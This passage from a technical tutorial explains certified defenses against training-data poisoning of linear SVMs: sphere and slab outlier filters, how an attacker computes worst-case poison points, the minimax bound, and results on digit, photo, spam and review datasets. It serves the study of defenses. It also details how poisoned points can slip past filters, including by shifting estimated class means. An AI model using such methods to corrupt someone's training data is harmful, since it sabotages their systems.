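The margin depends only on a and b, and the slab restricts only a. The sphere requires a² + b² + ‖w‖² ≤ r_y². A nonzero w leaves less room for a and b without lowering the margin, so the attacker sets w to zero. The problem then lies in the plane that passes through μ_y and contains the direction of θ and the line between the means, so the attacker chooses only two numbers, a and b, even for images with 784 pixels.

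To find a and b, we first compute a as if there were no slab. If |a| exceeds s_y divided by the distance between the means, we reduce it to that limit and keep the sign of a. We then set b = −√(r_y² − a²). The reduced value is optimal because the margin, with b chosen this way, is a convex function of a. In the example, a would be −1.8 without the slab. The limit is 4/4 = 1, so a = −1 and b = −2.83, as before.

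How much the slab helps depends almost entirely on the direction of θ. The next table keeps the same means, radius and slab and shows the worst loss for the label +1:

| θ | Sphere only | Sphere and slab |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2.8 | 2.66 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 4 |

The slab stops the attack completely when θ points along the line between the means and has no effect when θ is perpendicular to that line. For θ = (0.6, 0.8), even a slab of zero width would leave a loss of 2.2, because much of θ lies in a direction that the slab does not restrict. With thousands of features, there are thousands of such directions, and only the sphere limits the attacker in them.

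### Emails made of whole words

The sphere solution assumes that the attacker can submit any vector of real numbers, but word counts must be non-negative whole numbers. This constraint makes the problem an integer quadratic program. The objective is still linear, but the feasible points are now isolated, so a search can no longer move continuously from one to a better one. Solving such programs can take a lot of computation.

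In a two-word example, suppose the average spam email contains "winner" 1.5 times and "meeting" 0.5 times, θ gives these words weights of 0.6 and −0.8, and the sphere has radius 2. Without the whole-number constraint, the worst point labelled spam is (0.3, 2.1), with a margin of −1.5 and a loss of 2.5. Rounding it gives (0, 2), which fails the filter because it lies 2.12 from the mean. Only ten whole-number emails pass, and the worst of them is (1, 2), one "winner" and two "meetings", with a loss of 2.0.

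Dropping the whole-number constraint is called relaxation. It can only enlarge the feasible set, so the relaxed loss of 2.5 is an upper bound on the loss of any real email, which is all a certificate needs. An attack needs an actual email, and its loss of 2.0 is a lower bound on the worst case. Steinhardt and colleagues compute the two separately, using the relaxation for the upper bound and an integer solver for the attack. If the solver stops early, the email it returns is still valid, but another may have a higher loss.

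For the largest text collection they studied, 25,000 reviews from the film site IMDB with 89,527 distinct words, the integer solver could not find even an approximate solution. They instead used randomised rounding, a heuristic for converting the relaxed point into whole numbers. In its usual form, it rounds each coordinate up with a probability equal to its fractional part, and down otherwise. In the two-word example, 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3, and 2.1 becomes 3 with probability 0.1. This preserves the expected value of each coordinate and, because the margin is linear, the expected margin.

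Rounding does, however, increase the expected squared distance from the mean, by f(1 − f) for each coordinate with fractional part f. Here it rises from 4 to 4.3. Only one of the four possible roundings, (1, 2), passes the filter, and it comes up 27% of the time. With thousands of words, these increases add up, so an attacker has to aim for a point well inside the sphere or repair the rounded point afterwards.

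The problem can be easy even when the features must be whole numbers. Suppose the features record only whether each word is present, and the filter's sole rule is that an email may contain at most 50 different words. The attacker then sorts the words by y times their weight and takes the 50 lowest, leaving out any for which this product is positive. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that dynamic programming can often minimise a linear function over a discrete set efficiently. The difficulty in their text experiments comes from combining whole-number features with the sphere and slab constraints.

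The analysis omits constraints of this kind for images, although pixel values also have a limited range. An upper bound remains valid because the true feasible set is smaller than the one used, but some attack points may not be possible images.

### Other losses and more than two classes

The reduction works for any loss that is a non-increasing function of the margin. Such a loss is largest where the margin is smallest, so it has the same worst point for each label as the hinge loss. One example is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), which is about 1.95 at the worst point in the sphere, (0.2, −2.4), where the hinge loss is 2.8. The logistic loss is strictly decreasing and never reaches zero, so it has no counterpart to the case in which all feasible points tie.

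The squared loss, (1 − margin)², rises again once the margin exceeds 1, so its worst point may not be the one with the smallest margin. In the sphere example, feasible margins range from −1.8 to 4.2. The squared loss is 7.84 at the lower end and 10.24 at the upper end, so its worst point is one that the classifier labels correctly, with a margin of 4.2. The attacker can still find this point by solving two linear problems per label, one for each end of the range, because a convex function on an interval has its maximum at one of the ends.

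The ramp loss, which caps the hinge loss at 1, never increases with the margin, so a point with the smallest margin still maximizes the loss. But the ramp loss is not convex in θ, and the upper bounds of Steinhardt and colleagues depend on convex training. An attacker could trap the learner in a bad local minimum, which the bounds would not account for.

The reduction also covers only one classifier at a time. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) need the point with the largest difference between the losses of the current classifier and the one the attacker wants. For the hinge, this difference is linear in x within each of a few regions, determined by which of the two losses are positive, so the attacker can solve one linear problem per region. The difference between two logistic losses has no such linear regions and is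 not concave, so a search may stop at a point that is not the worst.

With K classes, a linear classifier has a weight vector θ_k for each class and predicts the class with the highest score ⟨θ_k,x⟩. A common multi-class hinge loss is the largest of 0 and 1 + ⟨θ_k − θ_y, x⟩ over all the wrong classes k. The attacker can fix a label y and a wrong class k, maximise that linear function, and repeat this for every pair. This takes K(K − 1) linear problems, which is 2 for two classes and 90 for the ten digits. Under the sphere filter each has a closed form:

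1 + ⟨θ_k − θ_y, μ_y⟩ + r_y‖θ_k − θ_y‖

The multi-class logistic loss is log Σ exp(⟨θ_k − θ_y, x⟩), with the sum over all K classes. Maximising it exactly is harder than in the binary case because it is a convex function of several score differences. But the logarithm of a sum of K exponentials exceeds the largest exponent by at most log K, so the same linear problems give the worst loss to within log K, or about 2.3 for ten classes.

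### Why the step fails for deep networks

A deep network replaces the score ⟨θ,x⟩ with a function f(x) that is not linear in x. The largest hinge loss still occurs at the smallest margin yf(x), but minimising yf(x) is no longer a linear problem. A local search can miss the minimum even in a network with one input and two hidden units, such as f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which computes |x|. Suppose the filter accepts x between −1 and 2 with the label −1. The margin is then −|x|, which has a local minimum at each end of the interval. A search that starts at x = −0.5 moves left and stops at −1, where the loss is 2, and misses the loss of 3 at x = 2. Kernel SVMs have the same problem because their scores are also nonlinear in the input.

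Training a deep network is not convex either, so the upper bound would fail even if the attacker's problem were easy. Steinhardt and colleagues say their method might still produce useful attacks on such models.

The linear step applies to a neural network when its weights are fixed and the learner trains only a linear classifier on its output. Steinhardt and colleagues do this for Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, using 2,048 features per image from the existing network Inception-v3. The attacker minimises a linear function over feature vectors, so the sphere and slab formulas hold unchanged. Some of those vectors may not be the features of any photograph. An upper bound over all of them still covers every real image, but to carry out the attack, an attacker would have to find a photograph whose features come close to the worst point.

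## Training as a game between attacker and learner, 2017

In practice, a learner retrains after the attacker corrupts the training set. This creates a bilevel problem in which the attacker maximizes test loss and the learner minimizes training loss. Steinhardt and colleagues replace the attacker's objective with training loss, so the attacker maximizes the same loss that the learner minimizes. The result is a zero-sum game that is convex on the learner's side, and an efficient algorithm can bound its value.

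### From test loss to a shared objective

Let L(θ; S) be the total hinge loss of θ on a set of points S. The first replacement is to measure the damage as (1/n)L(θ; D_c), the average loss on the n clean training points, instead of on the test data. Clean points and test points come from the same distribution, so the two averages should be close if the dataset is large and a cap on ‖θ‖ prevents overfitting. As Koh and colleagues note, this approximation works only for indiscriminate attacks. The average loss on the clean data is a poor measure of an attack on one particular email.

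The second replacement adds the loss on the poisoned points. Since the hinge loss is never negative, this can only raise the total:

(1/n)L(θ; D_c) ≤ (1/n)L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

This inequality holds for every θ, including the one that training produces. The two sides are close when the poisoned points have low loss under the trained classifier.

The analysis also simplifies the filter. A real filter discards some clean points, but the analysis assumes that the learner keeps all of them.

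The right-hand side is exactly what the learner minimises. The most that an attacker can make of it is therefore

M = max over D_p ⊆ F of min over θ of (1/n)L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p),

where D_p has εn points and θ ranges over all vectors with ‖θ‖ ≤ ρ. This is the minimax loss. If the approximations hold, no attack with εn points can push the test loss above M, and the test error can't exceed M either because the hinge loss is at least as large as the error. The sum runs over (1+ε)n points but the divisor is n, so M is (1+ε) times the average loss on the combined set.

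Costa and colleagues make only the first replacement, which stays closer to the attacker's real goal but leaves the players with different objectives and the problem non-convex. The second replacement removes that difficulty by counting loss on the poisoned points as damage, although misclassifying a poisoned point harms nobody.

### Letting the attacker move second

Computing M directly would mean searching over sets of εn points and training a classifier for each candidate set. Steinhardt and colleagues reverse the order of play instead. The learner commits to a θ, and the attacker replies with the worst possible set for that θ. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the value of the game can only rise:

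M ≤ min over θ of max over D_p ⊆ F of (1/n)L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

To prove this, take any classifier θ′ and any attack D′. The loss of θ′ under D′ is at least the loss of the classifier that fits D′ best, and at most the loss of θ′ under its worst attack. The best fit to D′ therefore never has a higher loss than θ′ has under its worst attack. This holds for every pair, including the attacker's best D′ and the learner's best θ′.

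The order in which the players move can change the result. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, gives the example of two players who each choose a number between −1 and 1. One chooses x to make (x − y)² small, and the other chooses y to make it large. If y is chosen first, the other player sets x equal to y and the result is 0. If x is chosen first, its best value is 0, the other player sets y to 1 or −1, and the result is 1.

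With a fixed filter, that worst set is a single point repeated εn times, so the reversed game reduces to minimising one function of θ:

U(θ) = (1/n)L(θ; D_c) + ε × (largest hinge loss of θ over F)

The bound M ≤ U(θ) holds for every θ, but it is looser when θ is badly chosen. At θ = 0 every point has loss 1, so U(0) = 1 + ε, and M cannot exceed 1 + ε for any data or filter. In the sphere example of the previous section, the worst loss under θ = (0.6, 0.8) was 2.8, so with ε = 0.03 the attacker can add at most 0.084 to that classifier's clean loss.

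U is convex, whatever F looks like. The clean part is an average of convex functions. For the other part, let w(θ) be the largest loss over F. For any two classifiers u and v, any t between 0 and 1, and any feasible point,

ℓ(tu + (1−t)v) ≤ t ℓ(u) + (1−t) ℓ(v) ≤ t w(u) + (1−t) w(v).

The right-hand side is the same for every feasible point, so the inequality also holds for the point with the largest loss under tu + (1−t)v, whose loss is w(tu + (1−t)v). So w is convex. The proof does not depend on the shape of F, which could be a ball or a list of a dozen permitted emails. The shape affects only how hard it is to find the worst point.

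Koh and colleagues use the standard SVM penalty instead of a cap on ‖θ‖. This adds (1+ε)(λ/2)‖θ‖² to U, which remains convex. The factor 1+ε appears because the learner averages over all (1+ε)n points, while U divides by n.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose every clean point has yx = 1, and the filter accepts any point with yx between −2 and 4. There is one weight θ, with a cap of ρ = 2. The clean loss is max(0, 1 − θ). When θ is positive, the worst feasible point has yx = −2 and loss 1 + 2θ. When θ is negative, the worst point has yx = 4 and loss 1 + 4|θ|. Together these give

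- U(θ) = 1 + ε + (1 + 4ε)|θ| for θ ≤ 0;
- U(θ) = 1 + ε − (1 − 2ε)θ for θ between 0 and 1;
- U(θ) = ε(1 + 2θ) for θ ≥ 1.

The function falls until θ = 0 and rises after θ = 1. Between 0 and 1, its slope depends on whether ε is below or above 1/2.

When ε is below 1/2, U falls until θ = 1, where it equals 3ε. An attacker can reach this value by placing all the poison at yx = −2. The learner still chooses θ = 1, where the clean loss is 0 and each poisoned point has loss 3. So M = 3ε, which is 0.9 at ε = 0.3.

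Yet no attack does any harm. As long as θ is below 1, raising it lowers the clean loss at rate 1 and raises the poisoned loss at a rate of at most 2ε, which is less than 1. The learner therefore always ends at θ = 1 or higher, where every clean point has zero loss. At ε = 0.3, the certificate allows an error rate of up to 90%, but the true worst case is 0%.

**ε above 1/2.** Now U is lowest at θ = 0, where it equals 1 + ε, the highest value M can ever take. At ε = 0.6 this is 1.6. The outcome depends on where the attacker puts the poison:

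| Poison at yx = | Trained θ | Clean loss | Poison's share of the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| −1.6 | 1 | 0 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| −5/3 | anything from −0.6 to 1 | 1.6 to 0 | 0 to 1.6 | 1.6 |
| −1.7 | −0.588 | 1.588 | 0 | 1.588 |
| −2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

When the poisoned points are just below −5/3, the learner chooses θ ≈ −0.6, which fits them exactly and misclassifies every clean point. The clean loss is about 1.6, so the bound is tight.

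At exactly −5/3, the poison pulls θ down with strength 0.6 × 5/3 = 1, and the clean data pull θ up equally strongly. The objective is therefore flat between −0.6 and 1, and every θ in that range is a minimiser. The training software determines which one the learner returns. Any penalty on the length of θ, however small, would select θ = 0, with a clean loss of 1. An attacker who wants to be sure of the damage therefore places the poison slightly below −5/3, which slightly reduces the total loss.

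The rows for −1.6 and −1.7 have almost the same total loss, but the first attack is harmless and the second destroys the classifier. At −1.7 the learner fits the poison, which moves the loss from the poisoned points to the clean ones. The bound is loose at ε = 0.3 because the learner leaves the poison unfitted, so the whole 0.9 comes from the poisoned points. Koh and colleagues describe this failure in real attacks with small ε, but on the image datasets used in 2017 the learner fitted the poison almost perfectly except at the smallest ε.

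### Attacks as probability distributions

In the example, the lowest value of U equals M, so reversing the order of play costs nothing. In general it can, because the attacker has to choose a whole number of points. Suppose the attacker could instead choose any probability distribution π over F and spread a total weight of ε according to it. The objective would be

(1/n)L(θ; D_c) + ε × (expected hinge loss of θ under π).

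This is convex in θ and linear in π. A mixture of two distributions is again a distribution, so the attacker's options form a convex set even if F is a list of isolated points. By the minimax theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann, the order of play makes no difference when the objective is convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising one, and both choose from closed, bounded, convex sets. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) includes a proof of this case among its exercises. A linear function is concave, so the theorem applies here, and the value of the game for attacks of this kind is exactly the minimum of U.

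A small change to the example shows what whole points can cost. Let the filter accept only yx = −2 and yx = 4, and keep ε = 0.6. U doesn't change, because its worst points were always one of these two, so its minimum is still 1.6. The best distribution puts 17/18 of the weight on −2 and 1/18 on 4, which makes the average −5/3. With 5 clean points, the attacker has 3 points to place:

| Points at −2 | Points at 4 | Total loss after training |
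|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 |

So M is 1.5 and the bound of 1.6 is slightly too high. With 90 clean points and 54 poisoned ones, the attacker can place 51 at −2 and 3 at 4, which makes M exactly 1.6.

For larger datasets the effect is usually tiny. Let θ* be the minimiser of U, and suppose the highest loss of any feasible point under θ* is positive. The attacker's best distribution uses only points that reach this loss. If the feasible inputs of each class form a convex set, the attacker can replace the points of one class by their weighted average, which is feasible, has the same margin under θ*, and contributes the same gradient as the points it replaces. Two distinct points, one for each class, are therefore enough to reach the minimum of U.

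The attacker must still split εn points between the two locations, and rounding the split to whole numbers moves at most half a point from one to the other. If B is the largest loss of any feasible point under any allowed θ, the rounding changes the objective by at most B/(2n). So M is within B/(2n) of the minimum of U, which is 0.00055 for 10,000 clean points and B = 11.

Koh and colleagues prove a broader result for SVMs and logistic regression. Again assuming convex feasible sets, the attacker can reproduce the classifier from any poisoned set with copies of just two distinct points, though the numbers of copies may be fractional. Costa and colleagues point out that this doesn't justify restricting their own problem to two locations, because their attacker must add an exact whole number of points with preset labels. The rounding argument above concerns only the value of M. It doesn't guarantee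 that the rounded attack produces nearly the same classifier, and the example at −5/3 shows that a slight change in the poison can move θ a long way.

Data-dependent filters break the theory at an earlier step. Suppose the clean points of one class have mean 0, and the filter accepts points within distance 1 of the class mean, computed with the poison included. With ε = 0.3 and all the poison in this class at 1.3, the mean moves to 0.3 and the poison passes. By symmetry, it also passes if it is all at −1.3. But if half is at 1.3 and half at −1.3, the mean stays at 0 and the filter rejects both halves. A mixture of two permitted attacks may be forbidden, so the attacker's options no longer form a convex set and the minimax theorem doesn't apply. The bound from reversing the order of play remains valid, but it may be well above M.

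### The algorithm

Each step in minimising U uses a subgradient, which can be found from the worst point, the one in F with the largest loss at θ. Let g be a subgradient of that point's loss at θ. At any other θ′, the largest loss over F is at least that point's loss, which is at least its loss at θ plus ⟨g, θ′ − θ⟩. So g is also a subgradient of the largest loss at θ.

The algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues starts with θ = 0, a running sum z = 0, a step size h and a best bound U* = ∞. It then repeats these steps εn times:

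1. Find the feasible point with the largest loss under the current θ.
2. Compute U(θ), and lower U* to this value if it is smaller.
3. Compute the subgradient g of U. This is the clean part, −(1/n) times the sum of yx over clean points with margin below 1, plus ε times −yx for the worst point if its margin is below 1. Subtract g from z.
4. Set θ = hz. If this θ would be longer than ρ, first reduce h until its length is exactly ρ, and keep the smaller h from then on.
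5. Add the worst point to the attack set D_p.

At the end, U* is an upper bound on M, and D_p is an actual attack with εn points. Training a classifier on the clean data and D_p together gives a lower bound on M.

This run uses the one-dimensional example with 90 clean points, ε = 0.6 and h = 0.1. At θ = 0 all feasible points have loss 1, and the tie is broken in favour of yx = −2.

| Step | θ | Worst yx | U(θ) | g | Next θ |
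|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 1.600 | 0.2 | −0.02 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 4 | 1.668 | −3.4 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.32 | −2 | 1.664 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −2 | 1.660 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| … | | | | | |
| 18 | 0.02 | −2 | 1.604 | 0.2 | 0 |

After 18 steps θ is back at 0 and the cycle starts again. Each cycle adds 17 points at −2 and one at 4, the same split as in the best distribution. After 54 steps the attack has 51 points at −2 and 3 at 4, and training on it gives a total loss of exactly 1.6. The upper and lower bounds are equal, so M is 1.6. The objective is again flat, for θ between −0.5 and 0.25, so the clean loss of the trained classifier could be anything from 0.75 to 1.5.

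A conference reviewer of the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues asked why the attack should consist of the points from these early steps, and suggested running the algorithm until it converges and repeating the final point εn times. In the example, if the final point is −2, 54 copies of it give a total loss of 1.5, a little less than the mixture achieves. If the final point is 4, the learner fits all the data perfectly with θ = 1 and the total loss is 0. The best reply to a fixed classifier can therefore be a very bad attack on a learner that retrains. Collecting the replies to a series of classifiers avoids this problem. Koh and colleagues compromise by running the algorithm for a while before they start to collect points.

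### Why the gap is at most the average regret

The proof comes from online learning, which studies a learner who makes a series of decisions and sees the loss function for each one only after making it. Regret is the total loss of the decisions minus the total loss of the best single decision in hindsight. Here the decisions are the classifiers θ₁, …, θ_T, with T = εn, and the loss function at step t is

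f_t(θ) = (1/n)L(θ; D_c) + ε ℓ(θ; x_t, y_t),

where (x_t, y_t) is the worst point for θ_t. The regret is then

Regret(T) = Σ f_t(θ_t) − min over θ of Σ f_t(θ).

Each term f_t(θ_t) in the first sum equals U(θ_t), because (x_t, y_t) is the worst point for θ_t. The sum divided by T is therefore the average of U over the run, which is at least U*.

In the second sum, θ is the same at every step. Dividing by T leaves the clean loss unchanged and gives each collected point a weight of ε/T, which is 1/n. The result is (1/n)L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p), the learner's training objective. Its minimum over θ is A, the learner's total loss after training on the collected attack.

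Putting the two together gives

U* − A ≤ Regret(T)/T.

M lies between the two bounds, A ≤ M ≤ U*. The right-hand inequality holds because every value of U is at least M. The left-hand inequality holds because M is the largest loss that any attack can force, and D_p is one of those attacks. The reviewer initially doubted the left-hand inequality because D_p and the classifier trained on it may not be part of an optimal solution of the game, but accepted after the response that the inequality doesn't require them to be.

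In the run above, the average of U over the 54 steps is 1.634 and A is 1.6, so the average regret is 0.034. The true gap is 0 because the first θ happened to minimise U.

The argument is a case of a general method for solving games, in which one player uses a low-regret learning algorithm and the other always gives the best response. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) credits the method to Freund and Schapire. Orabona uses regret to prove the minimax theorem itself, and the same reasoning works here. If the attacker may choose a distribution, T doesn't have to equal εn and can be as large as we like. If the average regret tends to zero, the gap does too, and the value of the game must equal the minimum of U.

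### How fast the gap shrinks

It remains to show that the regret is small. Suppose first that θ never reaches the cap, so that h stays constant and each step is simply θ_{t+1} = θ_t − h g_t. For any fixed classifier u with ‖u‖ ≤ ρ, expanding the square gives

‖θ_{t+1} − u‖² = ‖θ_t − u‖² − 2h⟨g_t, θ_t − u⟩ + h²‖g_t‖².

Adding these equations over all steps cancels every distance except the first and the last. The first is ‖u‖, because θ₁ = 0, and the last is not negative, so

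Σ ⟨g_t, θ_t − u⟩ ≤ ‖u‖²/(2h) + (h/2) Σ ‖g_t‖².

By the definition of a subgradient, f_t(θ_t) − f_t(u) is at most ⟨g_t, θ_t − u⟩. The left-hand side is therefore at least as large as the regret against u. Taking u to be the best classifier in hindsight gives

Regret(T) ≤ ρ²/(2h) + (h/2) Σ ‖g_t‖².

The first term favours large steps and the second favours small ones. If no point is longer than R, then ‖g_t‖ is at most (1+ε)R, and the best compromise is h = ρ/((1+ε)R√T). The average regret, and with it the gap, is then at most

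(1+ε)ρR/√T, with T = εn.

At a given ε, four times as much clean data halves this guarantee.

When θ does reach the cap, the algorithm reduces the step size h. Steinhardt and colleagues state the corresponding bound, ρ²/(2h₁) + ½ Σ h_t‖g_t‖², where h₁ is the initial step size, without proof. Orabona's book proves the constant-h bound for a closely related algorithm that keeps h fixed and shortens θ only when it exceeds the cap, so the 1/√T rate doesn't depend on the missing proof. Steinhardt and colleagues add that the cap often forces h to shrink in proportion to 1/t. The sum then grows only logarithmically, and the average regret falls at the faster rate of (log T)/T.

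These worst-case guarantees can be far too pessimistic. For the run above, with ρ = 2, the bound on the average regret is 0.40, about twelve times the actual 0.034. For the 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7 that Steinhardt and colleagues use, ε = 0.3 gives 3,902 steps. If ρR were 10, the formula would guarantee a gap of at most 0.21, more than twice the upper bound they report for that dataset.

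The algorithm and one round of training produce U* and A, and the gap is their difference, so the formula is not needed in practice. U* is a valid upper bound on M however large the regret is. Someone who needs only this bound can run the algorithm for more than εn steps, or minimise U with any other convex solver.

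## What the 2017 certificates showed and what they assumed

The algorithm in the previous section bounds M, a training loss, but the owner of a spam filter cares about errors on new mail. To connect the two, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that a classifier has about the same loss on the clean training data as on test data. They also assume that training would give much the same result if the outlier filter removed some clean points.

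### Training loss and test loss

The two losses should be close for any classifier chosen without looking at the clean data. But the attacker sees the clean data first and can look for a classifier that does well on those points and badly on others.

This could happen on Dogfish, which has 1,800 training photographs with 2,048 features each, so some directions in feature space are orthogonal to every training photograph. Adding a long vector in one of these directions to θ leaves every clean training margin unchanged but changes the scores of new photographs, which usually have some component in that direction. Poisoned points that push θ this way could ruin the classifier without raising its clean training loss.

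A cap on the length of θ limits the damage. By a theorem of Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n clean points, for every classifier with ‖θ‖ ≤ ρ:

test loss ≤ clean training loss + ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)))

Here R is the greatest length of any input. (The hinge loss can reach 1 + ρR, so strictly the second square root should be multiplied by 1 + ρR instead of ρR.) Statisticians call such a result uniform convergence because it holds for all the classifiers at once, including whichever one the attacker makes the learner choose. The first term, 2ρR/√n, is twice the guarantee on average regret after n steps of online learning, a similarity that Kakade and colleagues point out.

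At 95% confidence, the added term is about 3.2ρR/√n, which is 0.028ρR for the 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7 (MNIST-1-7) and 0.076ρR for the 1,800 photographs in Dogfish. The product ρR must be at least 1, since otherwise no point could reach margin 1. If ρR were 10, the term would be 0.28 for MNIST-1-7 and 0.76 for Dogfish, several times the bounds from the experiments, which are for the training loss and omit this term. The theorem shows that the assumption becomes safe as n grows, but it proves little for a dataset as small as Dogfish.

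### Clean points that the filter removes

Steinhardt and colleagues set their thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter alone rejects 30% of the clean points. In their analysis, the model nevertheless trains on all the clean points.

A fixed filter rejects the same clean points whatever the attacker does, so one could redo the analysis with only the points that pass, but the result would cover only mail that resembles those points. If 30% of honest mail fails the filter, a guarantee of at most 10% error on the rest allows an overall error of 0.7 × 10% + 30% = 37%. This figure is pessimistic because it assumes the classifier gets all the mail that fails the filter wrong, which is rare. Steinhardt and colleagues found similar results whether or not they removed the clean points outside F. They concede that the version with removal is harder to verify and could in theory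 create a vulnerability.

When a filter depends on the data, the attacker can influence which honest points it removes. In the previous section's one-dimensional example, poison at 1.3 moved the class mean from 0 to 0.3, so the filter accepted values between −0.7 and 1.3. It would then remove honest points between −1 and −0.7, on the side opposite the poison. Koh and colleagues mention this kind of attack in a footnote but leave it out of their analysis, an omission that favours the learner.

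### What the learner has to know

The bound U(θ) includes the loss on the clean data, so computing it requires having that data. The owner of a deployed filter has only a mixture of clean and poisoned points, and wouldn't need a certificate if they could separate the two. The method is therefore useful for assessing a design. An engineer takes a dataset believed to be clean, proposes a filter and a cap on θ, and computes how much harm an attacker with εn points could have done. The result applies to a deployed system only to the extent that the system's clean data resemble that dataset.

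A conference reviewer of the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues warned that readers might misinterpret the word "certificate", which has a strong meaning in complexity theory. The warning is fair, because computing U(θ) proves a bound on the training loss under a fixed filter, but the step to test error is an approximation. Another reviewer argued that nobody should conclude a model is robust because the method finds no sensitivity to attack. That objection would be decisive if the method produced only attacks, but a low U* covers every attack in F, including those that nobody has tried. The reviewer was right, however, that the conclusion holds only for one model, loss and regularisation scheme, and does not extend to a different classifier trained on the same data.

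The game also allows the attacker only one move, before training starts. Many systems keep learning while in use, and an attacker can watch them and adapt. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) derive certificates against such an attacker for mean estimation and linear classifiers in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. These certificates also require the distribution of the clean data, which is seldom known in online learning. The researchers therefore tune the learner's settings on a collection of known distributions, balancing performance without poison against the certified worst case, hoping that the real distribution is similar.

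Even where its assumptions hold, the 2017 bound can be far above the true worst case, as in the earlier example, where the bound was 90% but no attack could do any harm. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) offered certificates for standard training that are also complete, meaning they succeed whenever the model is safe.

### Digits and photographs behind a fixed filter

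Steinhardt and colleagues trained SVMs on four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Training points n | Features d | Error without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | digit 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% |
| Dogfish | dog or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% |
| Enron | spam or not | 4,137 | 5,166 | 3% |
| IMDB | good or bad review | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% |

In the first set of experiments, the learner applied the sphere and slab filters together, in the oracle version that uses the true class means.

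On both image datasets, the upper bound U* stayed below 0.1 even at ε = 0.3, when the attacker adds 3,902 digits or 540 photographs. Under the assumptions above, no attack of that size can push the error rate above 10%. The attack that the algorithm collected while running reached a training loss almost equal to U*, so M lies in a very narrow range and a better search could have raised that loss only slightly.

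The attacks did less harm than the bound allows, and the highest test error on either dataset was 4%. At large ε, loss on the poisoned points doesn't explain the difference, because the learner fitted those points almost perfectly. A more likely reason is that the hinge loss also penalises correct predictions with margins below 1.

The attack on MNIST-1-7 put all its points in one class, with most of them clustered tightly around one location on the edge of F. The algorithm could have placed them anywhere, so the clustering is consistent with the earlier argument that an attacker needs very few distinct points.

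The minimax attack did clearly more damage than two baselines, the gradient attack mentioned earlier and a label-flipping attack that copied clean points, reversed their labels and kept only the copies that passed the filter. These filters make label flipping harder, since an image of a 7 labelled 1 passes only if it is close enough to the average 1. A designer who tested the filter only against these baselines would have underestimated the worst case, though it was still mild on these two datasets.

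The result depends on how strict the filter is. Koh and colleagues later raised the Dogfish error to 8% with only ε = 0.03, against filters that discarded just 5% of each class and estimated the means from poisoned data.

### Spam and film reviews

The attack did much more damage on the text datasets. On IMDB, adding 750 fake reviews to 25,000 real ones (ε = 0.03) raised the test error from 12% to 23%. Every fake review had to pass the oracle filter, so the attack didn't rely on a badly estimated class mean. Label flipping again failed, and the gradient method does not apply to word counts, which must be whole numbers.

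On both Enron and IMDB, the upper bound was far above the training loss that the attack achieved. Part of the gap comes from relaxing integer word counts to allow fractions, which raises the upper bound, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of counts that can then be fractional.

The attack also falls short of the best possible one, because the integer solver used for Enron is only approximate and the randomised rounding used for IMDB must start from a point inside the sphere, leaving room for the distance that rounding adds. Suppose the sphere has radius 10 and the relaxed review has 400 words with a fractional part of 0.1 each. Rounding adds 400 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 36 to the expected squared distance from the class mean. To stay within a squared distance of 100 on average, the attacker must start from a relaxed review at distance 8, because 64 + 36 = 100. This gives up a fifth of the radius.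 Koh and colleagues report that the 2017 attack left room for rounding by using a conservative threshold, which made it less effective. They calculated the effect of rounding in their own attacks, which reached 29% on IMDB at the same ε.

The minimax method produced an attack with a measured error of 23% on IMDB, so this SVM with this filter is unsafe on that dataset, however loose the upper bound is. The high upper bound is inconclusive, since it might reflect a real danger or only the use of fractional word counts. The method therefore failed to certify either text dataset.

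Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the weakness to the many irrelevant words, which enlarge F without moving the classes further apart. A reviewer asked whether an oracle that knows the true means could also use the covariance, which records how much the data vary in each direction. The method can handle such a filter. With covariance matrix Σ, the sphere becomes an ellipsoid, {x : (x − μ_y)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ_y) ≤ r²}, and the term r‖θ‖ in the worst loss becomes r√(θᵀΣθ). The attacker could then place points far from the class mean only in directions where honest data also vary a lot. In practice, the learner would have to estimate Σ as well as the means, and the attacker could try to corrupt that estimate too.

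### When the poison moves the class means

In the second set of experiments, the learner computed the class means from the combined data. Suppose one class has m poisoned points for n_y clean ones, all of them at displacement v from the true mean, and write t = m/n_y. The estimated mean moves by tv/(1+t), which leaves the poison at v/(1+t) from the new mean. The sphere therefore accepts the poison as long as

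‖v‖ ≤ (1+t) r.

If the classes are equally large and the attacker puts all the poison in one of them, then t = 2ε. At ε = 0.05, the poison can lie 10% farther out than a fixed sphere allows, rising to 60% at ε = 0.3.

The slab suffers more. It measures displacement along the line between the two class means, and moving one mean sideways rotates that line. Let Δ be the vector from the other class's mean to this one, before poisoning. A fixed slab requires ⟨v,Δ⟩ ≥ −s for a point that moves towards the other class. With poisoned means, the condition becomes

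⟨v,Δ⟩ + (t/(1+t))‖v‖² ≥ −(1+t)s.

The extra term ‖v‖² is never negative, so any displacement, even a perpendicular one, makes the condition easier to satisfy. At the largest distance the sphere allows, the limit on movement towards the other class grows from s to (1+t)(s + tr²).

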